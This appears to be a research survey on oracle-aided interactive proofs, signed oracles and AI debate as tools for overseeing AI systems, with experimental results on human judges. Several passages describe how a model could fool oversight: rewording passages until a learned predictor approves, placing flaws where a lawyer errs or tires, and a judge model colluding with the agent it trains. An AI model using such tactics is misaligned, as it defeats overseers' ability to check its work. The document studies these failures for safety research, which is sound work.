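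1. The prover runs the computation and finds a polynomial G such that G(1) is the first query, G(2) the second, and so on. It also calculates F(z) = P(G(z)), so that F(1), F(2) and so on are the answers.
2. It commits to G and F.
3. Using Kilian's argument of knowledge, it shows that it knows polynomials G and F that match the commitments, and that the computation outputs 1 if its i-th query is G(i) and the answer is F(i).
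4. The verifier picks a random field element u, and the prover opens G(u) and F(u).
5. The verifier queries the oracle at G(u) and accepts if the result is F(u).

Step 3 shows, without involving the oracle, that the output follows from the recorded answers, whether or not they are true. Step 5 checks all the answers together.

For example, if the four companies are numbered 0 to 3, the polynomial P(z) = z(3 − z)/2 matches the register, since P(1) = P(2) = 1 and P(0) = P(3) = 0. A program that looks up companies 1 and 3 and outputs 1 if both hold licences should output 0, because company 3 doesn't hold one.

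A prover who claims that the output is 1 can use the correct queries, G(z) = 2z − 1. The correct F is P(2z − 1) = −2z² + 5z − 2, which is 1 at z = 1 and 0 at z = 2. The prover needs a polynomial that is 1 at both points, so it commits to F(z) = 1. If the verifier picks u = 10, the prover opens G(10) = 19 and F(10) = 1. The oracle returns P(19) = −152, or 42 modulo 97, and the verifier rejects. The false F agrees with the correct one only at 1 and 50, so the verifier accepts it with probability 2/97, or about 2%.

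The general bound comes from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. A nonzero polynomial of total degree D, in any number of variables, equals zero at a random point with probability at most D/|F|, where |F| is the number of field elements. With one variable, this is the familiar fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots.

In the protocol, G has degree at most S. If P has degree d, then F and P(G(z)) both have degree at most S · d. If they differ anywhere, they agree at a random u with probability at most

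S · d / 2^λ,

where λ is a security parameter and the field has at least 2^λ elements. For a million queries, d = 1,000 and λ = 128, this is about 3 in 10^30. A cheating prover could also try to break the commitments or Kilian's argument, but its chance of success is negligible if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

One query is enough because a prover who lies about one answer must commit to a different low-degree polynomial, which is wrong almost everywhere. In an ordinary record of 400 answers, the same lie would change only one entry, and random checks would probably miss it.

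The impossibility proof for single-prover protocols also fails for such oracles, because it relies on changing the oracle at a single input, and changing a low-degree oracle at any input changes it at almost all of them.

The verifier's running time grows with the combined length of the input and the longest query, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input length. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, but it needs up to S · d oracle queries to construct F, many more than the S queries in the computation itself.

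### Databases need more than one variable

Chen and colleagues offer databases such as the web as an application, but their formal definition of a low-degree oracle doesn't fit a large yes-or-no database. The definition uses polynomials in one variable, and the theorem requires the degree to stay below a fixed power of the query length. A nonconstant polynomial of degree d can take the values 0 and 1 at no more than d points each, so a database with N records that contains both answers needs a degree of at least N/2. For a billion records, a query has about 30 bits, but the degree must be at least 500 million.

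The extension with log₂ N variables, which Chen and colleagues mention in their introduction, avoids this problem. Its total degree is 30 for a billion records. The protocol should still work if the prover commits to 30 polynomials in place of G, one for each bit of the query. For a million queries, F would then have degree at most about 30 million, and the verifier would still make one query.

A second reason to prefer many variables is that any d + 1 values of a one-variable polynomial of degree d determine it. A verifier who can make that many queries can write the polynomial down and no longer needs the oracle. The extension of a billion records has a billion coefficients, so a few queries don't reveal it.

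### Who supplies the extension

As in the sumcheck example, a verifier that can only look up records would have to read nearly all of them to calculate one value, and it can't trust the prover to supply that value.

The owner of the database can run a service that calculates values of the extension on request. Each request takes a billion multiplications, or a few seconds on a modern computer, and the verifier needs only one per computation. The owner can't publish a table of all the values instead, because 30 variables over a field with 2^128 elements give 2^3840 points.

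The protocol requires little computation from the verifier but much more from the prover. To construct F for a million queries, the prover needs the extension at about 30 million points. Computing them one at a time would take about 3 × 10^16 multiplications, or roughly a year at a billion per second, so the protocol could be impractical for the prover unless it finds a faster method.

The verifier must also trust the service. It can test whether the answers fit some low-degree polynomial, using a randomized test that Aaronson and Wigderson describe from the multi-prover theorem for NEXP. The test queries a function at a few points and, if the function is far from every low-degree polynomial, detects this with noticeable probability. This would expose a service that makes up values at random. But if the service uses the extension of a register with one altered record, its answers fit a low-degree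 polynomial perfectly, so they pass the test. Comparing a thousand random records with the real register would find the alteration only once in a million attempts.

If several independent organizations hold copies of the database, they can vouch for it with less work. They agree on a random point, and each uses its own copy to calculate the extension there. If two copies differ in any record, their values agree with probability at most 30/2^128, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. The owner could also sign ordinary answers, which doesn't require an extension.

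A verifier that can read the database once might not need a service. In the sumcheck protocol, the coordinates of the last point are the verifier's own challenges. The verifier can choose them beforehand, calculate the extension at that point while reading the records, and keep only the challenges and the result. During the conversation, it reveals the challenges one by one as usual. It can use each stored value only once, because the prover knows the point by the end of the conversation. This doesn't work for the protocol of Chen and colleagues, where the point G(u) depends on a polynomial the prover chooses.

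Changing one record changes the extension at almost every point. If company 3 gets a licence, the polynomial for the register becomes a + b − ab, which differs from the old one wherever neither coordinate is 0, or at about 98% of all points modulo 97. At (4, 6), the value rises by the record's weight, 24, from 59 to 83. Someone who has stored the value at that point can update it with a few multiplications. But a prover that committed to F before the change will almost certainly fail the final check afterwards, even if its computation never looked up company 3. The owner therefore has to keep an unchanged copy of the register until the verification is over.

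### Random oracles with added structure

Cryptographers have also designed oracles with this kind of structure to build proofs that other proofs are valid. Suppose a computation has a million steps, and after each step a computer produces a short proof that this step was correct and that the previous proof is valid. Anyone can then check the whole computation by checking the last proof.

Many proof systems use a hash function, which security analyses often treat as a random oracle. Checking the previous proof then includes queries to that oracle, so each new proof has to cover a computation with oracle calls. No succinct argument can do this for all computations with an ordinary random oracle. Chiesa and colleagues recount how cryptographers have avoided this limit by adding a low-degree encoding of the oracle, giving the parties arithmetized access to it, or having it sign its answers.

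The first two approaches work because the oracle is a model of a hash function. Cryptographers can choose which model to analyse, and they can build polynomials from the hash function's source code. A developer whose oracle is a lawyer has no such choice, so a security proof in one of these models doesn't imply that a similar protocol would work with the lawyer's judgments.

### Oracles with a known program

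Another way to restrict oracles is by how hard they are to compute. Hirahara, Lu and Ren introduced this idea in 2023 as bounded relativization. In *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, Egidy (2026) calls a statement C-relativizing if it is true for every oracle in the complexity class C.

IP = PSPACE is PSPACE-relativizing, meaning that it still holds when machines can query an oracle whose answers a program with polynomial memory can compute. A polynomial-memory machine can run that program instead of querying the oracle, so the ordinary single-prover protocol works for every problem the machine can solve. The verifier needs the program's text, which the protocol turns into a polynomial, but it doesn't need to query the oracle.

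Egidy studies a different restriction, to sparse oracles, which contain only a polynomial number of strings up to any given length. IP = PSPACE can still fail relative to a sparse oracle. Each stage of Sipser and Fortnow's construction adds at most one string, so the oracle it produces can be sparse. The construction is also a program for computing that oracle, so IP = PSPACE can fail even when a program can compute the oracle. This program can't run in polynomial memory, because IP = PSPACE would then hold.

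The developer doesn't have a program that computes the lawyer's judgments, though one of manageable size may exist, because a human brain is a physical system of limited size. The developer can get a trained predictor, a neural network trained on the lawyer's past decisions.

If the developer knows the network's weights, the predictor is an ordinary program made of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations. The computation then contains no oracle calls, so the classical single-prover protocols apply, even if the result depends on every one of the predictor's answers. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing proof systems for running neural networks, from image-recognition networks to large language models.

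But the proof then certifies the predictor's output on the contract, not the lawyer's judgment. Suppose the predictor approves all 400 passages, but the lawyer would reject passage 273. An honest prover can produce a valid proof that the predictor approves every passage, and repeating the proof won't reveal the mistake, because the proven statement is true.

Guan and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment has the same limitation, because its oracle was a trained classifier. If the classifier labels most views of a badly written 4 as a 9, the verifier will correctly accept that the majority vote was 9. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens, since it used only images for which the majority vote was right on the smallest circuit.

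A dishonest prover makes this problem worse. A model that writes contracts can try different wordings until the predictor approves a passage that the lawyer would reject. If each rewording of a bad passage has an independent 1% chance of approval, at least one of 100 rewordings will be approved about 63% of the time. The search is easier if the predictor's weights are public, because the model can run the predictor itself and calculate which changes in wording would raise the passage's score.

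The developer can test the predictor by asking the lawyer about a random sample of, say, 300 passages. If she agrees with the predictor on all of them, the developer can be about 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of passages of that kind. The test gives little evidence about passages that a model has written to fool the predictor.

It is safer to sample from the questions that the computation sends to the predictor about the contract under review. If the predictor is wrong on only a small share of these questions, a robust computation gives the same result as it would with the lawyer's answers. But this still requires a robust computation, so it doesn't help when all 400 passages must be right.

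Chen and colleagues describe their low-degree protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn, and list a broader class of "learnable" oracles as an open problem. A theorem about learnable oracles could cover a lawyer only if it allowed for cases where the learned model and the lawyer disagree.

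## Oracles that sign their answers, and proofs that hide private data

A lawyer can sign her answers, even though they don't form a low-degree polynomial. Once she does, a prover can't change an answer without forging her signature, and a verifier can check a result that depends on every answer without asking her anything.

### Signing the question together with the answer

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The signer keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. She uses the signing key to compute a short string, the signature, for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages they chose.

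A signed oracle signs each query together with its answer. If O(q) = a, the signed oracle returns

(a, σ), where σ is a signature on the pair (q, a).

If the lawyer signed only the word "approved", a prover could attach her approval of passage 12 to passage 273.

The prover can now claim to know a list of queries, answers and valid signatures such that M, run on x, makes exactly these queries and outputs 1 when given these answers. This claim replaces the claim that M^O(x) = 1. An ordinary program can check such a list without querying O, so standard succinct arguments such as Kilian's apply again. If the lawyer rejected passage 273, a prover claiming that she approved it would have to forge her signature.

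As with a hash tree, proving that such a list exists isn't enough, because valid signatures on false answers may well exist even though nobody can feasibly find them. The prover therefore has to use an argument of knowledge, so that we could extract a forged signature from any prover who cheats successfully.

In the earlier protocols, a prover's query represented the model's own prediction of the lawyer's answer. Signed answers have to come from the lawyer herself, so she must answer all 400 questions, and a developer who can afford only ten answers gains nothing. Signing is more useful when the answers already exist, as in a database, or when many people want to check the same result.

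### Proofs that check other proofs

*Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) introduced signed oracles for a different purpose. Suppose Alice runs a long computation to get y = F(x) and publishes y with a short proof. Bob then computes z = G(y) and wants to convince Carol that z = G(F(x)) without recomputing F. His proof has to show that he computed G correctly and that he had a valid proof from Alice.

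The known short, non-interactive proofs relied on a random oracle. Bob's proof would therefore have had to cover the oracle queries made in checking Alice's proof, which known methods couldn't do. Paul Valiant faced the same problem in 2008, and could only conjecture that his construction was secure once a concrete function replaced the random oracle.

In Chiesa and Tromer's solution, only the prover queries the oracle, and each proof takes four queries. On input x, the oracle draws a random string r and signs the pair (x, r). The signature shows that the oracle drew r after the prover had settled on x, so r can replace the random challenge that a live verifier would send. Bob only has to check signatures to check Alice's proof, which is an ordinary computation. The prover must also submit its witness to the oracle for signing, so the security proof can find the witness among the prover's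 queries.

This oracle was part of the proof system, and its answers were random strings. In 2026, two groups independently applied signatures to answers that contain the data a computation works on, such as database records or a physician's opinion.

### A certificate that anyone can check

An AI system that works with someone for weeks does more computing after every message, so a proof about its work should be extended as the work continues. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, construct such proofs for oracles that sign their answers. After each step, the prover updates a short proof that everything so far is correct, without keeping or repeating the earlier steps. Anyone can check the proof without querying the oracle, so if the oracle is a database, an auditor can check the proof after the database has gone offline. For a deterministic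 computation of T steps with short queries and answers, the proof's length grows only like a power of log T.

The construction assumes that learning with errors is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations in which each equation contains a small random error. In the security proof, a computation starts in the correct state and ends with a false result, so some step must lead from a state that the program can reach with true answers to one that it can't. This step either breaks the program's rules, which the proof system prevents, or uses a false answer with a valid signature, which would be a forgery.

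Goldwasser and Kalai also construct updatable proofs for robust computations with unsigned oracles. To check these proofs, the verifier needs some oracle queries and a secret key. The key hides from the prover which answers the verifier will check.

Without secrecy, the verifier can be made to accept a false claim. Suppose a public verifier uses no randomness and checks 40 of a lawyer's 400 answers to confirm that she approved a majority of the passages. Anyone who has the proof can work out which 40 it checks. If she approves only those passages, the verifier sees the same answers as if she had approved all 400, so it wrongly accepts that she approved a majority. The full impossibility theorem needs a more careful construction, because the oracle cannot depend on the verifier's public parameters. The theorem applies when these parameters are much shorter than the input and the verifier makes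 far fewer queries than the computation.

### When the verifier must not see the data

The record of a computation may contain information that the verifier shouldn't see. In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. An occupational physician is the right person to judge whether the records support this. The employer needs to know that the conclusion is sound, but the employee shouldn't have to hand over the records.

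In their other example, a company has designed a drug molecule, and a possible partner wants evidence that it works as claimed. Getting that evidence requires assays, which are laboratory tests of properties such as toxicity. The partner could run the assays itself if it had a sample, but it could also analyse the sample to find the molecule's structure, which is the company's trade secret.

In both cases the confidential data is a witness w, and the claim is that some w satisfies D^O(x, w) = 1, where x is the published conclusion and D is a program that queries the physician or the laboratory. x must also identify the employee or the molecule, because otherwise the employer would learn only that somebody's records support the conclusion.

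There are two standard ways to say that a protocol protects the witness:

- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, there must be an efficient program, the simulator, that doesn't know the witness but produces conversations almost indistinguishable from the verifier's real ones. Anything the verifier could work out from a real conversation, it could also have worked out with the simulator.
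- Witness hiding: the verifier may learn something about the witness, but it can't come away with a complete valid witness, whether the prover's or a different one. A protocol that reveals half of the molecule's structure could be witness hiding, but it wouldn't be zero knowledge.

### Why the verifier ends up with the witness

In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues proved that with a random oracle, some computations have no witness-hiding argument. The result holds even if the verifier may work as long as the computation itself, or polynomially longer, which matters because an employer might accept a slow check that protects the records. It also rules out zero knowledge, because a zero-knowledge proof hides any witness that is hard to find from public information.

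The proof reuses the table of random bits and the cheating prover that were used to rule out succinct arguments. The claim is that some row of the table is all zeros, and the witness is that row's label. When no row is all zeros, the cheating prover picks a random label w and acts as though row w were. The verifier can expose this only by querying row w.

If we overwrite row w with zeros in the real table, the claim becomes true, and an honest prover who knows w sends the same messages as the cheating prover did. The verifier can't tell the two provers apart until it queries row w, so it has to query that row with the honest prover too. Any such query contains the label w, which is the witness, so the verifier can find it by testing every label it has queried.

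In succinct arguments, the messages were too short to specify which row the verifier should query. Longer messages can specify the row, but doing so reveals the witness.

For large tables, the probabilities of the two kinds of error and of the verifier obtaining the witness add up to more than 0.36. About 37% of tables have exactly one all-zero row. So if each kind of error has a probability of at most 1%, the verifier must obtain the witness in more than 90% of those tables.

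If the rows stand for molecules and the columns for assays, the verifier can't ask about a molecule without naming its structure. The rows of the table are independent, but in real assays similar molecules tend to give similar results. So the theorem rules out a private protocol that works for every oracle, but someone might still find one for a particular assay.

Robustness doesn't solve the problem either. It lets the verifier make only a few random queries, but a single query asking whether a molecule binds to its target can contain the molecule's whole structure.

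### An opponent who would learn the secret too

Adding a second, opposing prover makes succinct verification possible for every oracle, as long as one of the two provers is honest. It doesn't do the same for privacy, because if both provers know the witness, the dishonest one can send it to the judge.

If only Alice knows the witness, it must stay hidden from Bob and the judge together, since they may cooperate. A single verifier can run both Bob's honest program and the judge's program while interacting with Alice. It then reaches the judge's verdict and learns exactly what Bob and the judge would have learned. A witness-hiding debate would therefore give a witness-hiding argument with one prover, which the theorem rules out.

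This combined verifier has to do Bob's work as well as the judge's, so it may be slow. That would matter for succinct verification, but the impossibility result for privacy covers slow verifiers too. The result applies to a debate only if an honest Bob can run in polynomial time, as in doubly efficient debate.

### Proving that a hidden record carries valid signatures

With a random oracle, the verifier had to make a query itself to find out whether an answer was genuine. A signature removes this need. Chiesa and colleagues prove that with a signed oracle, every oracle-aided computation has a zero-knowledge argument that is also succinct. They assume collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, even with access to the signed oracle. The protocol has four steps:

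1. Both parties obtain the oracle's verification key.
2. The prover runs D on x and w, sends each query to the signed oracle, and keeps a record of the queries, answers and signatures.
3. Using a zero-knowledge argument of knowledge, the prover shows that it knows a witness and a record for which D accepts and every signature is valid.
4. The parties repeat step 3 many times, and the verifier accepts only if every run succeeds.

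The prover could convince the verifier just as well by sending the whole record, but that would reveal the physician's questions about the employee's medical history. Step 3 therefore uses a version of Kilian's protocol in which the few places the verifier reads reveal nothing about the rest.

One run may accept a false claim with probability up to about 3/4, but 128 runs reduce this to about 1 in 10^16. The verifier's running time grows with the length of x but only as a power of log T, where T is the running time of D. The verifier never queries the physician or the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues kept the construction simple to show that such a proof is possible, and they suggest replacing its components with those of a modern system such as Flock for practical use.

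### What the signer sees and what the signature proves

The protocol hides the witness from the verifier but not from the signer, who must see the questions to answer them. So the physician reads the medical records, and the laboratory learns the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer keeps the questions and the signing key private and signs only genuine answers.

If the drug company ran the assays in its own laboratory, it could avoid showing its molecule to outsiders, but it would hold the signing key and could sign any results it liked. The signer has to be someone the company trusts with its secret and the partner trusts to report the results honestly.

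A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key gave this answer to this question, but not that the answer is true. If the physician misreads an electrocardiogram, the prover can still give a valid proof that the employee is fit. Zero knowledge makes such mistakes harder to catch, because the employer never sees the question and so can't put it to a second physician. The employer could insist beforehand on a program D that requires signed answers from two physicians, at twice the cost.

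The model also assumes that the signer gives the same answer whenever the prover repeats a question, but a noisy assay may not. If a toxic molecule passes a test 5% of the time, a company that repeats the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one signed pass, and it can leave the failures out of its record. To prevent this, the laboratory has to log its tests and return the first result whenever someone requests the same test again.

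The signer may be a piece of trusted hardware, the owner of a database, or a person.

| Signer | Who sees the questions | What a valid signature proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware that runs a program | nobody outside the device, if its isolation works | this program produced this answer | the program's judgment, or the security of the device |
| Database owner | the owner, unless it signs every record in advance | the database contained this record | the record itself, or its date |
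| Physician or laboratory | the physician or the laboratory's staff | this signer gave this judgment or result | the judgment or the measurement |

Trusted hardware suits oracles that are themselves software, such as AI models, but it can't examine a patient. If it runs a model trained to predict what the physician would say, its signature certifies only the model's prediction.

In the simplest arrangement that Chiesa and Tromer describe, a trusted manufacturer puts the same signing key into every device, so anyone who extracted it from one device could sign false answers as any of the others. They also describe giving each device its own key, certified by an authority that could revoke a stolen key without replacing every device. Another option is to divide signing among several organizations, which protects the key as long as enough of them are honest.

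Databases are the easiest case, because signing a record takes almost no computation and the owner can do it automatically. But a signature stays valid after the record changes. If a company loses its licence, a prover can still present the old signed record. Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including the version of the database in the query, so that the verifier can insist on a recent one.

Having a person sign the answers is the most expensive option, because each answer takes that person's time. In the medical example, this may add little expense, since a physician reviews the assessment anyway. In the contract example, it would mean paying the lawyer to read all 400 passages.

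## How well human judges and live databases fit the oracle model

A signed answer proves what the lawyer said, and the other protocols prove what a computation outputs when it uses the answers she would give. None of them proves that she is right, because every theorem so far defines the correct result as M^O(x), whatever O answers. If the lawyer approves a passage that later costs her client millions, an honest prover can establish that she approved it, and the verifier is right to accept. The theorems also assume that a person or a database behaves like an oracle.

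### The argument for results that relativize

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team defends the oracle model with the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to matter for AI safety. They argue that the verifier is usually a person, whom we can question but can't write down as a circuit or ask about the field elements that arithmetization needs. A proof technique that fails on an arbitrary black box will therefore fail on a person too.

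The team doesn't define exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result, and they would welcome a counterexample, because techniques that don't relativize are often stronger. They apply the heuristic only where people, or something equally messy, do the checking, and treat it only as a necessary condition. Giving all parties the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI models' intuition, so *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle to represent the latter.

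Following the heuristic usually means replacing single or cooperative provers with competing ones, as debate does for PSPACE and cross-examination does for NEXP. The team also gives a version for RE, the class of problems where a program eventually confirms every "yes" answer, however long it takes. In that version, the competing provers can point to places in a table of unlimited size. One reader asked whether a dishonest prover could then keep the verifier busy forever. Irving replied that the verifier's work stays below a fixed polynomial, and that a dishonest prover can't force much extra work on an honest one.

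Chen and colleagues accept that a single prover fails for arbitrary oracles, so they restrict the problem. Their theorem for robust computations fits the reasoning behind the heuristic quite well. It works for any lawyer, without a theory of how she thinks, as long as a few changed answers wouldn't change the result. Their theorem for low-degree oracles, however, requires structure that no lawyer's judgments are known to have.

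Li and colleagues argue that the black-box assumption must be dropped. They write that all earlier theoretical work on debate shares this assumption, and their lower bound shows that no protocol that keeps it can do much better than theirs.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The heuristic is a reason not to assume structure that people don't have, while the lower bound shows how much researchers lose by assuming none. They need an assumption about human judgment that is weaker than assuming access to its source code and that an experiment could test.

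### A person's answer depends on more than the question

An oracle always answers x with O(x), but a human judge's answer may also depend on when she gets the question, what she has just read and how the question is worded.

Phrasing is the easiest of these to represent, because the wording is part of x. "Is clause 31 acceptable?" and "Clause 31 follows industry practice. Is it acceptable?" are two different queries, and O may answer them differently. This is a problem if the prover can choose the wording. In the contract check, the program M copies each passage word for word, so the prover can't add a flattering introduction, although the model did write the contract. In recursive debate, Alice words the sub-claims herself, so she can test many phrasings against her own prediction of the judge and submit the one she expects to get the answer she wants.

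Tiredness is harder to represent because it makes the answer depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the lawyer misses 2% of bad passages in the morning and 10% in the afternoon. A model can exploit this by putting a bad passage near the end of the contract. If the developer shuffles the passages and the lawyer reads half of them in each session, she has the same 6% chance of missing any bad passage. Shuffling doesn't make her more accurate, but it prevents the model from choosing when she reads a bad passage.

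The protocol for stochastic oracles allows random answers, but it assumes that the probabilities stay fixed and that the judge can ask the same question repeatedly and get independent answers. A lawyer who is asked the same question twice will probably remember her first answer and repeat it. The judge would therefore have to ask many lawyers, and the probability would then describe the group rather than any one lawyer.

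Attention also depends on what else the person sees. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, points out that an auditor may struggle to stay alert for a rare failure when nearly all the material is fine. A lawyer reading 400 mostly harmless passages has this problem. Debate may reduce it, since she reads only a disputed passage, but knowing that one of the models objects to that passage may also influence her.

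In a comment on Irving's work, RogerDearnaley asks for a much richer theory of human error. He notes that people make more mistakes when they are ill, rushed or stressed, and that these mistakes may be mostly random. Manipulation, however, produces errors in a predictable direction, and this difference matters a great deal for a protocol.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

Suppose five judges each get 10% of questions wrong, independently. The majority is wrong only if at least three err on the same question, which happens about 0.9% of the time, and this rate keeps falling with more judges.

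If all five judges err on the *same* 10% of questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more judges who make the same mistakes doesn't help. In a more realistic case, 5% of questions mislead everyone and each judge also makes independent mistakes on 5% of the rest. A majority vote of five judges is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, because voting removes nearly all the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones.

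Experts share errors too. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Polling more physicists wouldn't have corrected this error. Experiments and a new theory eventually did, but a developer who has to reward a model's answer today can't wait for that.

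Shared errors also weaken the suggestion that developers could make a computation robust by asking several people each question. The extra answers mean a prover needs to tell more lies about the oracle, but they don't help when everyone honestly gives the same wrong answer, because the prover then doesn't need to lie about it.

An error is worse still if a prover can locate it. Suppose the lawyer misjudges four kinds of passage out of 400. She misses a flaw in a randomly chosen kind 1% of the time. If a model has learned which four kinds she misjudges, it can put every flaw there and she will miss them all, though her measured accuracy is still 99%.

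Training can produce this effect without any intention to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimizing AI-generated research for human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch. They add that AI models may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have no practice spotting. Models that share weights and training data may also repeat each other's mistakes, so 50 reports may provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones would. They think existing forms of debate have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

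### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes the testable assumption that the human oracle H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and a rule that uses this assumption. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong.

Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it, with one addition:

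1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks each possible question as rejected or not.
2. The rejected questions may make up at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. If the debate asks H a rejected question, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob could reject exactly those answers and correct them, so Alice can't rely on the judge's mistakes. When both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that still holds when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Because Bob may also overrule correct answers, she loses even when her claim is true if she has no such argument.

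Bob has to fix R before the argument starts, because otherwise he would reject whichever question turned out to be decisive. R is far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, right after the debaters see the main question. The judge can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, resetting him to the saved state each time. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions might matter, which could be very hard, and Irving doesn't know how to build up R gradually as the debate goes on. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

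The choice of μ matters most. Suppose μ consists of 100,000 questions that lawyers commonly get, all equally likely, including the 400 about this contract. With ε = 1%, Bob may overrule 1,000 answers, so he can overrule all 400 about the contract, and Alice can never win. The reader Wei Dai made essentially this objection using questions about whether computer programs halt. The questions that bear on any one program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob can reject them all.

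Now suppose μ covers only the 400 passages, so Bob may overrule four answers. Alice can still show that the lawyer approves most passages if the true number is 300, but a single overruled answer defeats the claim that the lawyer approves all of them. The rule now has a sensible effect, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the lawyer is right on 99% of these model-written passages. Her record on ordinary contracts may be poor evidence of that. Irving warns that trained debaters could steer the judge towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life and mostly answered wrongly by her.

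Wei Dai also asked how anyone could determine ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving offered two methods. A developer can sometimes pay for better judgments, from larger teams with more time and expertise, and count how often the ordinary judges disagree with them. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. The second method, which Irving himself says "isn't amazing", measures how much error the arguments can tolerate, not how much the judges make.

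### What a safety case needs from human judgment

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI has sketched one for an AI agent that is trained through debate and then does research inside an AI company, in an isolated datacentre. Human judgment enters through a hypothetical computation M, which expands every branch of a debate and asks a judge about every final claim. M would take too much work to run, but debate is supposed to give nearly the same results with much less.

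Irving asks two questions about the safety of such a scheme. The first is whether the full computation, and every slightly altered version of it, would be safe. The second is whether training for debate produces one of those versions. Most of the theorems concern the second question. Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no", and a perfect protocol would then reproduce an unsafe result.

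The sketch therefore requires that human input reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that actually reach the judge. During training a model imitates the human judges, so this breaks down into two claims:

- The human judgments have limited systematic error compared with reality.
- The imitation has limited systematic error compared with the human judgments.

The errors can add up. If people are wrong on 3% of the questions and the simulated judge differs from them on 2%, the simulated judge may be wrong on up to 5%. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, so both claims are only about systematic errors.

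UK AISI suggests supporting the claim about people with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can look up the right answer. The sketch lists three weaknesses in this evidence: judges who do well in mathematics may do badly where nobody can check the answer, researchers may not know which biases to look for, and it isn't clear how small the error must be. The main worry about the imitation is that the judge model may deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent being trained. Tests showing that the judge model can't scheme in this way could support the claim about the imitation, but such tests may not be available for more capable models.

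Even a judge who answers every question correctly may accept an unsound argument. Alice could use "delivery" in different senses in different sub-claims, so that each is true as she means it but together they don't support her conclusion. A judge who sees only one final claim can't notice this. Cross-examination helps against such shifts in meaning, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't.

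In its sketch, UK AISI tries to keep the remaining errors harmless by choosing a setting where serious damage would take many bad actions. It also leaves out questions that involve value judgments, and expects moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which shares three authors with the sketch, Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about AI research. They argue that studying whether an AI system is safe involves many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test result implies about behaviour outside the test. Scientists in other fields can often correct such mistakes by trying again, but an overconfident safety assessment may lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

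### Experiments with judges

People mostly have different jobs in the theorems and the experiments. In doubly efficient debate, a program runs the protocol and a person answers one narrow question. In the experiments, a judge reads a whole exchange and picks a side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, likewise notes that the human has a different role in the formal guarantees. The accuracy figures below therefore don't measure how often the lawyer would misjudge a single passage, but they are better evidence about whether a judge's answer depends on who argues and on the judge's prior beliefs.

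Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many of them, the judge can question the consultant, who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues studied judges who had no text hidden from them, and found that these judges didn't consistently do better with debate than on their own.

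*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested the effect of prior beliefs by asking people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it before and after a debate or a consultancy. Debate made them more accurate, and consultancy slightly less so. The benefits were largest for people with mainstream views, so the effect of the format depended on who was judging.

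Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran larger experiments, with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person judged one case, and about half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The design tests whether debate can correct a shared bias. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

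| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, little-known developments | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, little-known developments | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, little-known developments | debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, little-known developments | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
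| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known developments | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

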